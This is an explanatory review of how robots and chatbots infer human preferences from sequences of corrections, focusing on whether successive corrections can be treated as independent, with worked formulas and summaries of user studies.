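# Learning from sequences of human corrections that depend on one another

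## What does it mean for one correction to depend on another?

Machine learning methods that learn from corrections estimate what a person wants from how they correct a system, such as by pushing a robot arm or typing a complaint to a chatbot. Many of these methods treat each correction as a separate piece of evidence. But people tend to make several corrections in a row, and a later one may make little sense without the one before it.

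A tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The draft is blunt, so she types "make it more polite". The chatbot softens the whole letter, including the paragraph that sets a deadline for the repair. She replies "only the opening". Someone who saw only that reply and the current letter could think she wanted everything after the first paragraph deleted. Seeing "make it more polite" as well would tell them that she wants a polite opening and a firm deadline.

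A correction is any human input that changes, or asks to change, what a system has just done or is about to do. Both of the tenant's messages are corrections, and so is a shove that moves a robot arm off its path. A request that starts a new task is not a correction, and neither is a full demonstration, in which the person performs the whole task instead of altering the system's attempt at it.

### From a correction to a probability

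Before a program can learn anything from a correction, it needs a list of things people might care about. These are features, measurable properties of the system's behaviour. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The tilt of the mug is one feature and its height above the table is another. The reward weights, written θ, are numbers that say how much a given person cares about each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the reward, a single score for how well a motion suits that person:

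reward(motion, θ) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot can measure the features but cannot observe θ directly. Only the person knows θ, so a push that lowers the mug is a hint about the weight on height. Such hints can teach the robot what the person wants only if the list includes the features that matter to them. If the chatbot's list had a single feature for the politeness of the whole letter, no setting of θ could express what the tenant wants.

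People also correct imperfectly. A hand on a heavy arm overshoots, and a hurried user types the first words that come to mind. The usual allowance for this is the noisily rational model, which describes a person who picks better options exponentially more often, but not always:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × reward(choice, θ))

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β at 0, the person chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time. With β at 1, they pick the best option about 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. With β at 5, they pick the best option more than 99% of the time. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. In the simulated robot tasks in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023), for example, people with β below 5 behaved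 almost at random.

Psychologists and economists used this formula long before roboticists did. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives its exponential form by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. A wider margin means a lower β.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program must divide by a normaliser to get a probability. The normaliser is the sum or integral of the same exponential over everything the person could have done. What the program infers from a correction therefore depends on the alternatives it assumes. These are easy to name when someone switches a robot off, because that person could have left it running. For a push on an arm, Jeon and colleagues take the alternatives to be every displacement the person could have applied. For the tenant, they would be every message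 she could have typed. Nobody can observe such a set, so the designer must guess it, and a wrong guess may make the estimates of θ worse. Leaving the normaliser out is safe only in special cases, because it generally changes with θ.

The noisily rational model runs from wishes to behaviour, and a learner has to go the other way. The likelihood is the probability that a person with given reward weights would have made the observed corrections. Bayes' rule combines it with the learner's starting beliefs, the prior, to produce the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward weights after it has seen the corrections:

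P(θ | corrections) ∝ P(corrections | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose a robot starts out treating it as equally likely that the person does or does not care about the height of the mug. If a downward push has probability 0.6 when height matters and 0.2 when it does not, then observing one raises the probability that height matters to 75%. A single correction leaves little to decide beyond the choice of model, but several corrections also require a decision about how to compute their joint likelihood.

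### What a shared θ explains and what it leaves over

Corrections from one person are always related, and no method assumes otherwise. Someone who pushes the mug down on Monday will probably push it down on Tuesday, because the same weights influence both pushes. Tosses of a bent coin are related in the same way. An observer who doesn't know the coin's bias has reason to expect another head after a run of heads. Once the observer learns the exact bias, the earlier tosses no longer help predict the next one.

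Conditional independence is the assumption that earlier corrections give no further information about the next one once the reward weights and the system's current behaviour are known. Under this assumption, an earlier correction can affect a later one only by changing the system's behaviour. For example, a push on Monday may alter the robot's path, and the altered path affects what the person does on Tuesday.

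One correction depends on another if the earlier one helps predict the later one, even when we already know what the person wants and which draft she is correcting. Suppose a tenant asks a program to make her letter more polite, finds the new draft too polite, and replies "only the opening". Someone who knew exactly what she wanted and had the draft, but hadn't seen her first message, would expect a reply like "make the second paragraph firmer". They would think "only the opening" unlikely, since those words alone barely express what she wants. If they had also seen "make it more polite", they would consider "only the opening" one of the likelier replies.

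Probability theory has an exact expression for a sequence like hers. Write the corrections as c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_K. The chain rule gives

P(c₁, …, c_K | θ) = product over t of P(c_t | c₁, …, c_{t−1}, θ)

where the product runs from the first correction to the last. This is an identity. It assumes nothing about the person, and each factor keeps everything that came before. The simplified version drops the earlier corrections and keeps only b_t, the system's behaviour at the moment of correction t:

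P(c₁, …, c_K | θ) ≈ product over t of P(c_t | b_t, θ)

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a product of this kind as the standard approach in robotics and argues against it. The approach is practical because each factor needs only one correction and one snapshot of behaviour, so a robot can revise its estimate of θ after every push with simple update rules. The exact version requires a model of how people respond to whole histories, and the number of possible histories multiplies with each new correction.

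The independence assumption is sometimes correct. Hoegerman and Losey give the example of a person who demonstrates the same task several times, ignoring the earlier attempts each time. Researchers who rely on the assumption also tend to state it. Jeon and colleagues multiply signals together only "if each observation is conditionally independent given the reward". Losey and colleagues start their derivation with the same condition and, in a footnote, refer readers to Li's work for corrections that are interconnected.

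The shortcut is still in use. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) study 876 corrections from 120 people and turn them into preference pairs, training examples that rate one piece of behaviour above another. Their log-likelihood is a sum over pairs, which is the logarithm of the simplified product. One version turns a single correction into 30 pairs.

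Work on chatbots usually makes a similar assumption without stating it. Existing methods "largely treat feedback as labels attached to turns", according to *Feedback by Design* (2026). *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), for example, applies labels to real conversations. A user's message may be labelled as a rephrased request, a complaint, a complaint with a fix attached, or a request for missing information. Each label describes how the message relates to the chatbot's previous reply, but none records whether the message narrows or cancels something the user said earlier. In the 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues annotated by hand, feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later turns, so runs of corrections are common in chat.

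### Four sources of dependence

**Compensation** is a correction that repairs a side effect of an earlier one. In the model case in robotics, from Li and colleagues, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on a table, and a person can hold only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from the wet patch brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag. The person then pushes the other arm to restore the bag's shape. Scored on its own, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind crushing the groceries.

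Knowing the robot's current path does not fix that reading. When the person makes the squeezing push, the bag is still in good shape, and nothing in the robot's motion shows that a repair is coming. The person accepts the squeeze because they plan to repair it later. Li and colleagues object that earlier methods ignore both the corrections people have made and the ones they are "planning to provide". Even the first factor in the chain rule is therefore hard to get right, because it has to score the first correction as the start of a sequence.

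When ten people physically corrected a robot arm, Hoegerman and Losey found that users often seemed to be fixing whatever had gone wrong in their previous correction. Chatbot users also have to make such repairs. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes recurring failures, including correct text that becomes corrupted after a user comments on an answer. For example, if a user asks for a shorter invitation and the chatbot drops the date of the party, the user must then ask for the date back.

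**Refinement** narrows or adjusts an earlier correction and leaves it in force. A customer tells the barber "shorter at the sides" and, after a few snips, "a bit less than that above the ears". Similarly, when the tenant follows "make it more polite" with "only the opening", she still wants politeness, but only in that part of the letter. A learner that scores "make it more polite" separately will credit weights that favour politeness throughout the letter, which she has since ruled out.

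With **retraction**, the earlier correction no longer stands. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build test conversations around this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. In one, a user asks the price of four bags and then suggests buying two. If the user drops the idea, the answer stays at $300, and if the user adopts it, the answer falls to $150. The suggestion is identical in both branches, so whether "two bags" should count depends only on the message after it. The simplified product cannot represent this, because a later message can add its own factor but cannot remove the one that "two bags" contributed.

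The remaining source of dependence is the person's **reaction to what the learner did with the last correction**. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to stop using exclamation marks, gets a reply with five of them, and repeats the request in capitals. She is using capitals because she was ignored, so they don't show that she dislikes exclamation marks more than she did before.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, measured something close to this dependence with a virtual dog. Participants were asked to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and they rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). In the final round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The first step of that route received an average rating of +9.8 from participants whose dog had behaved badly in the two earlier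 rounds, −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the same route in those rounds, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route. The goal and the rated step were the same for everyone, so the difference came from the dog's earlier behavior. Participants gave ratings rather than corrections, and the dog followed a script, so the experiment shows that feedback depends on past behavior in general, but not that it depends on how the dog handled a particular correction.

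A robot's past performance also affects whether people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that sorted coloured shapes. The participants tended to withhold needed corrections from an incompetent robot and to give unnecessary corrections to a competent one.

### When the wish itself changes

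All four sources assume that θ is fixed. The person wants the same thing throughout, and the corrections are linked by how people convey it. In preference change, what the person wants changes. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that she likes savoury food, later mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her first statement was true when she made it, and she isn't repairing, narrowing or withdrawing it. A single θ no longer describes her, so each correction needs its own θ_t.

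Losey and colleagues note that people's objectives can change from one day to the next, but their model holds the objective θ constant while the robot carries the mug. That is reasonable over a few seconds, but not for an assistant that stores preferences for months.

Retraction is the source easiest to confuse with preference change, because in both cases a new message overrides an old one. A remark that someone withdraws as a slip was never good evidence of what she wanted, whereas the savoury-food remark is outdated but still good evidence of last year's preference. Dey and colleagues call a preference "revised" whenever newer evidence supersedes it, a label that would fit either case.

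The wording of a correction often doesn't show whether someone is fixing a mistake or has changed their mind. A shopper who goes from four bags to two may have miscounted at first, or may have decided that she needs less. Today's bill is the same either way, but the reason matters when a program has to decide how many bags to put in next month's order.

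## How do robots learn when each correction counts separately?

The simplest way to learn from a series of pushes is to treat each one as a separate clue about what the person wants. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) showed how a robot arm could do this during a task, and Losey and colleagues expanded the method in a later journal article.

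Earlier robots usually treated a push as a disturbance. An arm under impedance control, the most common scheme, behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes and returns when they let go. A person who wanted a mug carried closer to the table had to keep pushing throughout the motion. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should use the push to update the reward weights θ and then change the rest of its motion.

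### From a push to a new plan

The robot starts with an estimate of the weights, written θ̂, and plans the trajectory that earns the highest reward under that estimate. A trajectory is the list of positions the arm will pass through from start to goal. When a person pushes the arm, the robot goes through five steps:

1. It measures the force that the push puts on its joints.
2. It bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The result, the corrected trajectory, is a guess at what the person would have liked the robot to do.
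3. It adds up each feature along both trajectories and takes the difference.
4. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature.
5. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights and carries on with the task.

The bending in step 2 turns a brief touch into a statement about the whole motion. If ξ_R is the planned trajectory and ξ_H the corrected one, then

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U

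U holds the force at the moment of the push and zeros at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads that force over neighbouring points, so the trajectory bends smoothly while its two ends stay fixed, and μ sets how far it bends. Without the spreading, the push would move only one point of the trajectory.

Steps 3 and 4 together make up the update rule:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a trajectory ξ, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a push raises the total for "close to the table" from 0.3 to 0.5 but also tilts the mug, which lowers the total for "upright" from 0.9 to 0.8. If the two weights start at 0 and 1 and α is 0.5, they end at 0.1 and 0.95. The robot now gives more weight to staying low, as the person intended, but the unintended tilt also makes it give slightly less weight to keeping the mug upright.

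Because the robot replans the whole trajectory in step 5, one push can improve parts of the task that the person never touched. Losey and colleagues tested this in simulation against a robot that bent its trajectory after each push but never changed its weights. The simulated person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot needed more corrections because each one fixed only the stretch of trajectory near the push.

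### Deriving the update

The update rule follows from the noisily rational model, applied to the corrected trajectory and with a penalty for effort. Bajcsy and colleagues measure effort by how far the corrected trajectory lies from the planned one, and λ sets how much that effort counts:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / Z(θ)

The term θ·Φ(ξ_H) is the reward, and Z(θ) is the normaliser, here an integral over every trajectory the person could have asked for. A robot cannot compute it in the middle of a task, so the researchers use Laplace's method, which approximates an integral by fitting a bell curve around a single point. They choose the planned trajectory as that point. The effort there is zero, so they replace Z(θ) with exp(θ·Φ(ξ_R)), and the likelihood becomes

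P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The published formula is a rough approximation because it leaves out factors that depend on θ, which a complete bell-curve calculation would include. Without them, larger weights in the direction of the push always fit better, so the likelihood has no peak and the prior has to limit their size. This prior is a bell curve centred on the robot's initial estimate, θ̂₀, with variance α.

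When there is more than one correction, conditional independence turns the joint likelihood into a product, so its logarithm is a sum. The most probable θ is then the one that maximises

sum over corrections of θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α

The effort term has gone because it doesn't contain θ. Setting the slope to zero gives

θ̂ = θ̂₀ + α × sum over corrections of [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Each new correction adds one term to the sum, which is the same as applying the update rule once more. In this derivation, the learning rate α is the variance of the prior, so a robot whose initial weights are less certain takes bigger steps.

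The last formula shows that learning takes little computation when corrections are independent, because the robot can discard each push as soon as it has used it. The update is a subtraction and an addition, so most of the work is in replanning. Researchers already knew the rule from methods that improve a robot between attempts, but here the robot had to respond within seconds at most, while the person was still standing beside it.

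Losey and colleagues also tested how much accuracy the rule loses by being fast. In a simple simulation, they compared it with a slower learner that kept a full probability distribution over two candidate values of θ. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses by not following the trajectory the person wanted. Normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast rule and 0.55 for the slower learner. Both learners treated corrections as independent, so the small gap comes only from the fast rule's other simplifications.

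### How earlier pushes still matter

Earlier pushes still affect how this learner interprets each new one, because they have already changed the trajectory it compares the new push with.

Suppose a robot carries a mug 60 cm above a table, but the person wants it at 20 cm. After the first push, the robot replans at 35 cm. A second push moves the weights further in the same direction, but by less, because the robot now compares the push with the 35 cm plan and the difference in features is smaller. If the robot then overshoots to 15 cm, the person pushes up and the weights move back. Once the height is right, the person stops pushing and the robot stops learning.

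The robot does not retain the reason for each push. Two people may push it differently but leave it with the same plan and the same weights, and it will then interpret their later pushes identically. It cannot tell when one of them is repairing a side effect of their last push, so Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead.

The rule also updates the robot's weights at every timestep in which the robot feels a force, so a single long shove enters the sum as several separate corrections, even though the person made only one decision.

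### What the first user study tested

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley campus community, all with technical backgrounds, and a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. Each participant tried every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used impedance control alone. The researchers chose the correct behaviour, showed it to the participants and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible.

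People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and it came closer to the desired behaviour. All three differences were significant at p < 0.0001. Participants also filled in a survey with seven-point scales, on which higher scores are better:

| Survey measure | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
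| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row was not significant. One participant felt that pushing hard enough sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode", which suggests that people could see the robot improve without knowing why.

The study is good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes. It provides little evidence about whether the robot should treat them as independent, because it compared the learning robot only with one that learned nothing. The tasks also favored the assumption of independence. In each task the robot had only one unknown weight to learn, so a push could not mislead it about a second preference and leave the person to correct the mistake.

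### Guarding against misleading pushes

Even a push unrelated to any other can teach the robot the wrong thing. Between 2018 and 2020, overlapping groups of researchers developed three refinements, each aimed at a different kind of mistake, that still score corrections separately.

Robots often learn from changes that the person didn't intend. Pushing an arm with seven joints in exactly the right direction is hard, so someone who lowers a mug will often tilt it too. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed that the robot assume the person meant to change a single feature. The robot picks the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the earlier example, the weight on staying low would still rise to 0.1, but the weight on keeping the mug upright would stay at 1.

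Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the robot's arm towards their body while lowering it. This person had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. With a perfectly accurate simulated person, the two versions of the robot behaved identically.

Results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught an arm that carried a cup too high, and in a harder task they also had to correct the cup's angle. On the harder task, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks, but people spent about as much time and force correcting the robot with either method.

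Participants in this study rated whether their corrections were sometimes "just meant to fix the effect of previous corrections I gave". The researchers combined this rating with answers to two similar questions about undoing mistakes, and the combined score was significantly better for the robot that updated one weight at a time. So the designers knew that some corrections repair earlier ones. They made such repairs less necessary, but the robot still treated any that remained as new information about what the person wanted.

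A second mistake is to be too sure. If a laptop sits next to a table, a push away from the laptop also moves the arm away from the table, and the robot may learn to avoid both. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give the robot a way to record that it is confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. They use a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The filter stores a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related, and it replaces the fixed learning rate α with a gain K that depends on this matrix:

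new θ̂ = θ̂ + K [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Each correction moves uncertain weights further than well-estimated ones. For example, if a single weight starts with a variance of 1, the pushes have a noise variance of 1, and the feature changes one for one with the weight, then the gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. The variance remaining after each correction equals the gain for that correction. The filter can also allow for small drifts in what the person wants, which keeps the variance from shrinking to zero.

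In simulations with 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position, the filter learned faster than the ordinary rule. The researchers matched the average step size of the two methods, so larger steps do not explain the advantage. The people were all simulated, and were designed to be biased by moving just one point of the trajectory towards where they wanted it.

With this filter, the robot can calculate how certain its estimate will be after the next correction before anyone gives that correction. Losey and O'Malley use this to have the robot choose the scene in which a push would teach it most. But the calculation accounts for the number of corrections and their noise, not for whether they agree, which matters when corrections are linked. In the one-weight example, the variance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whether the second push confirms the first or reverses it.

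The remaining mistake arises when the person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push also brings the arm nearer the table, so the robot wrongly learns to keep its arm low.

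Their remedy is to ask whether the push was a sensible way to produce the change that the robot noticed. Someone who wants the arm lower will push down. If she pushes mostly sideways, she probably wants something else. The robot works out the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of directions in which a push can act, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and β̂ is an estimate of β from the noisily rational model. If the actual push has a squared size of 10 and the gentlest alternative has 9, β̂ is 3.5. If the gentlest alternative has only 2, β̂ falls to about 0.44, a sign that the robot has misunderstood. The robot turns this estimate into a probability, w, that the person was correcting something it knows about, and shrinks the update to match:

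new θ̂ = θ̂ + α w [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

When w is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and when w is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. To set the probabilities, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people and checked that β̂ was higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature. They then ran a user study, also with 12 people, in which the model sometimes lacked the feature that needed correcting. Discounting reduced regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference when it was present.

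Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, and found a weakness. Some people who guided a cup away from their body also happened to guide it away from a laptop. The robot's model included the laptop but not the person's body, so the robot inferred with high confidence that these people wanted to avoid the laptop.

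The same weakness should apply to linked corrections. Suppose a person pushes one of the robot's arms directly away from a wet patch, which squeezes the grocery bag, and plans to fix the bag afterwards. The push is perfectly efficient, so the robot would have no reason to discount it. Bobu and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that each input may fit some hypothesis even though no hypothesis fits them all. Noticing that requires looking at several inputs together, but their method for pushes computes β̂ separately for each one.

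### Is the assumption still in use?

Newer work still builds on these older papers. Wang and Fitzgerald, whose 2026 method also scores each correction separately, cite the 2017 and 2018 papers on pushes and both papers on missing features.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address the same ambiguity that led to one-at-a-time updates. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so it is unclear which change the person wanted. They keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects in a virtual scene instead. If the person moves only the laptop, the correction can only be about the laptop.

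They tested this with a cup beside the laptop, using examples they generated themselves. None of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered from examples of the robot moving, but one could from examples of the laptop being moved. This makes each piece of feedback clearer, but the models don't account for the order in which a person gives the examples.

Wang and colleagues question three assumptions behind earlier work on corrections: that people correct a robot only when its objective is significantly wrong, that they can tell accurately when a correction is needed, and that they trade off precision against physical effort. They do not list the assumption that corrections are independent of one another, although the update rule depends on it just as much.

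## What shapes the next correction a person gives a robot?

Experiments show that people's corrections depend partly on how well the robot performed earlier and how its motion unfolded in the preceding seconds. A robot that scores each push separately assumes that the push depends only on what the person wants and what the robot is doing at that moment. There is much less evidence on whether one correction changes the next.

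### The robot's track record

In the 2025 shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, each participant supervised the robot arm through 64 trials. The arm had to put each shape into the hole of the same colour, and participants could grab and redirect it whenever they saw fit. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the robot was following a script.

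For half the participants, the script sent the arm to the right hole in 75% of trials, and for the other half in only 25%. The arm also moved in one of three styles. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an onlooker could guess the target early, and illegible motion first headed for the wrong target. Ten people saw each combination of competence and style.

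The researchers expected people to trust a competent robot and therefore to correct it later. With legible and predictable motion, they found the opposite:

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Time before the correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Share of the path still to travel, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
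| Share of the path still to travel, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |

All four differences were significant. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. An early push may therefore mean that the person cares a lot about the mistake, or only that they expected better from this robot. The model in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) predicts that people intervene less as their trust rises. This is compatible with the finding, because people could interrupt a trusted robot less often but sooner.

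The study's figures for missed corrections are harder to rely on because they conflict with its count of total corrections. The researchers report that people left 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's, and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's sound motions, compared with 9.8% of the competent robot's. The 30 people who supervised the incompetent robot saw 1,920 trials, and the robot was scripted to fail in 1,440 of them. At the published rates, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the researchers recorded 1,411.

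The numbers fit much better if the researchers accidentally swapped the labels for the share of failures that people left uncorrected and the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. If so, people missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, as the researchers originally predicted. The figures for unnecessary corrections may have a similar problem. This makes it doubtful that people withhold needed corrections from an incompetent robot, but the timing results do not depend on these labels.

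Legibility had less influence. It did not clearly change how early people stepped in or how accurately they judged whether the robot would fail. With an incompetent robot, people who pushed harder placed the shape slightly more precisely when the motion was predictable (a correlation of 0.18), but not when it was legible (0.01).

For the timing results, the researchers treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent data points. They acknowledge that this may have made the results look more certain than they are, because corrections from the same person tend to be alike.

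*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that people's trust in a robot after a failure depended mainly on how severe that failure was, but also on how severe the previous one was.

### The seconds before a correction

Someone who sees a robot stuck against a wall may wait to see whether it can free itself. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) described waiting 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in. The robot's position hardly changes during that wait, but the person corrects it only after it has been stuck for long enough.

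In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) looked for the causes of interventions in a larger set of recordings from the shape-sorting experiment, with 120 participants, 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. They trained a neural network to estimate, at each moment of a motion, the probability that the person had already intervened. The network used seven features, including how directly the arm was heading for its target and how efficient its path was. A second network used only efficiency, in line with the usual noisily rational model.

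The network with seven features predicted corrections better, which suggests that people react to more than inefficiency. The researchers also conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion and not just its current state, but their comparison cannot establish this because both networks processed the motion as a sequence. Testing it would require a third network given only the current state.

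Timing also helped to reveal where the person wanted the arm to go. When the researchers combined it with where the person gripped the arm and which way they first moved it, the estimate of the target improved for corrections that began in the first 90% of the motion. The benefit disappeared when they included last-moment corrections. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the target.

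Wang and Fitzgerald took a closer look at the run-up to a correction in November 2026. Their 876 corrections come from the same 120 people and all began in the first 90% of the robot's planned motion. They used preference pairs to learn a value for each moment, a number meant to track how acceptable the robot's behaviour is to the person. They built the pairs in four ways, two of which use what happened after the intervention and two what happened before it:

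| Method | What counts as better | Error in inferring the target | Error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The corrected motion over the rest of the planned one | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Timestep | The same, at 30 matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Decreasing | Each moment before the intervention over the next moment | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak-and-drop | Later moments up to a peak, then earlier ones | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

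These figures come from the runs in which the researchers tuned their models. The error in inferring the target is a divergence between the estimated and true locations, where zero is a perfect match. Behaviour after the intervention was most useful for inferring what the person wanted, while predicting when they would step in relied most on behaviour before it.

The researchers also tested two other models. One combined Timestep with Decreasing and did well on both tasks. The other adapted the method in *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), which assumes that people intervene when they expect to do sufficiently better than the robot. Five of the six models forecast corrections about as accurately for people left out of the training data as for people included in it, so the patterns are not just the habits of particular participants.

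Each model made its forecasts from the values in the previous 100 timesteps, or ten seconds. As a control, the researchers kept the same values but shuffled their order. Forecasts became significantly worse for five of the six models, so those forecasts depended on the order of the values and not only on their size. The exception was Timestep, which learns only from what happens after an intervention.

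This control shows that the timing of a correction is related to how the robot behaved beforehand, but not that one correction depends on another. This is because each motion in the analysis contains a single intervention, and the shuffled values describe only the robot's behaviour leading up to it.

Even the evidence about the robot's behaviour is incomplete. Shuffling hides which value is the most recent, so the forecasts may have become worse partly because the models could no longer identify the robot's current state. Shuffling only the earlier values would separate the effect of the robot's past behaviour from that of its current state.

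### Rewarding improvement

A robot's past can also change whether people approve of what it does. In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, the same step earned praise from people whose dog had behaved badly and criticism from everyone else. The researchers argue that trainers reward improvement over the learner's current level. They express this with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

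A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage of the action is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a dog can choose between routes worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of +5 if the dog usually takes the worst route, and −5 if it usually takes the best one. Praise should also fade as a good action becomes routine, because the action is no longer an improvement on what the learner usually does.

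The researchers built a learning algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as an estimate of this advantage. They compared it with TAMER, an older method that treats feedback as a fixed rating of an action. In one test, a trainer used many rapid rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the TAMER robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward, but the robot drove forward, because the reward was smaller than the earlier ones and TAMER had lowered its rating for staying still. Under COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

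The results of the dog experiment do not fit this formula exactly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but people whose dog did this rated it well below zero. Their ratings also did not differ significantly from those of people whose dog had switched from the best route to a worse one.

Later researchers have taken up the idea that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, but they have not settled how much this matters in practice. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) presents it as one of two ways to model human ratings. But Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, credit an earlier system, GUIDE, with superior performance on difficult visual tasks, even though GUIDE used people's ratings directly as rewards. A simple model of feedback can evidently be useful even if people don't behave as it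 assumes.

People may adapt their teaching even when the robot isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies in which people taught robots. In three of them, the robot learned nothing from the teaching, but its gaze and movements made it look responsive. People still changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing.

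### Does one correction change the next?

Corrections often follow a pattern over the course of a task. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people gave spoken instructions to a robot that scratched, fed or bathed them. They tended to watch at first, make frequent changes when the task was about 15% to 30% complete, and then make occasional small adjustments. As the robot gets closer to what the person wants, there is less left to correct, so this pattern doesn't mean that the earlier changes influenced the later ones.

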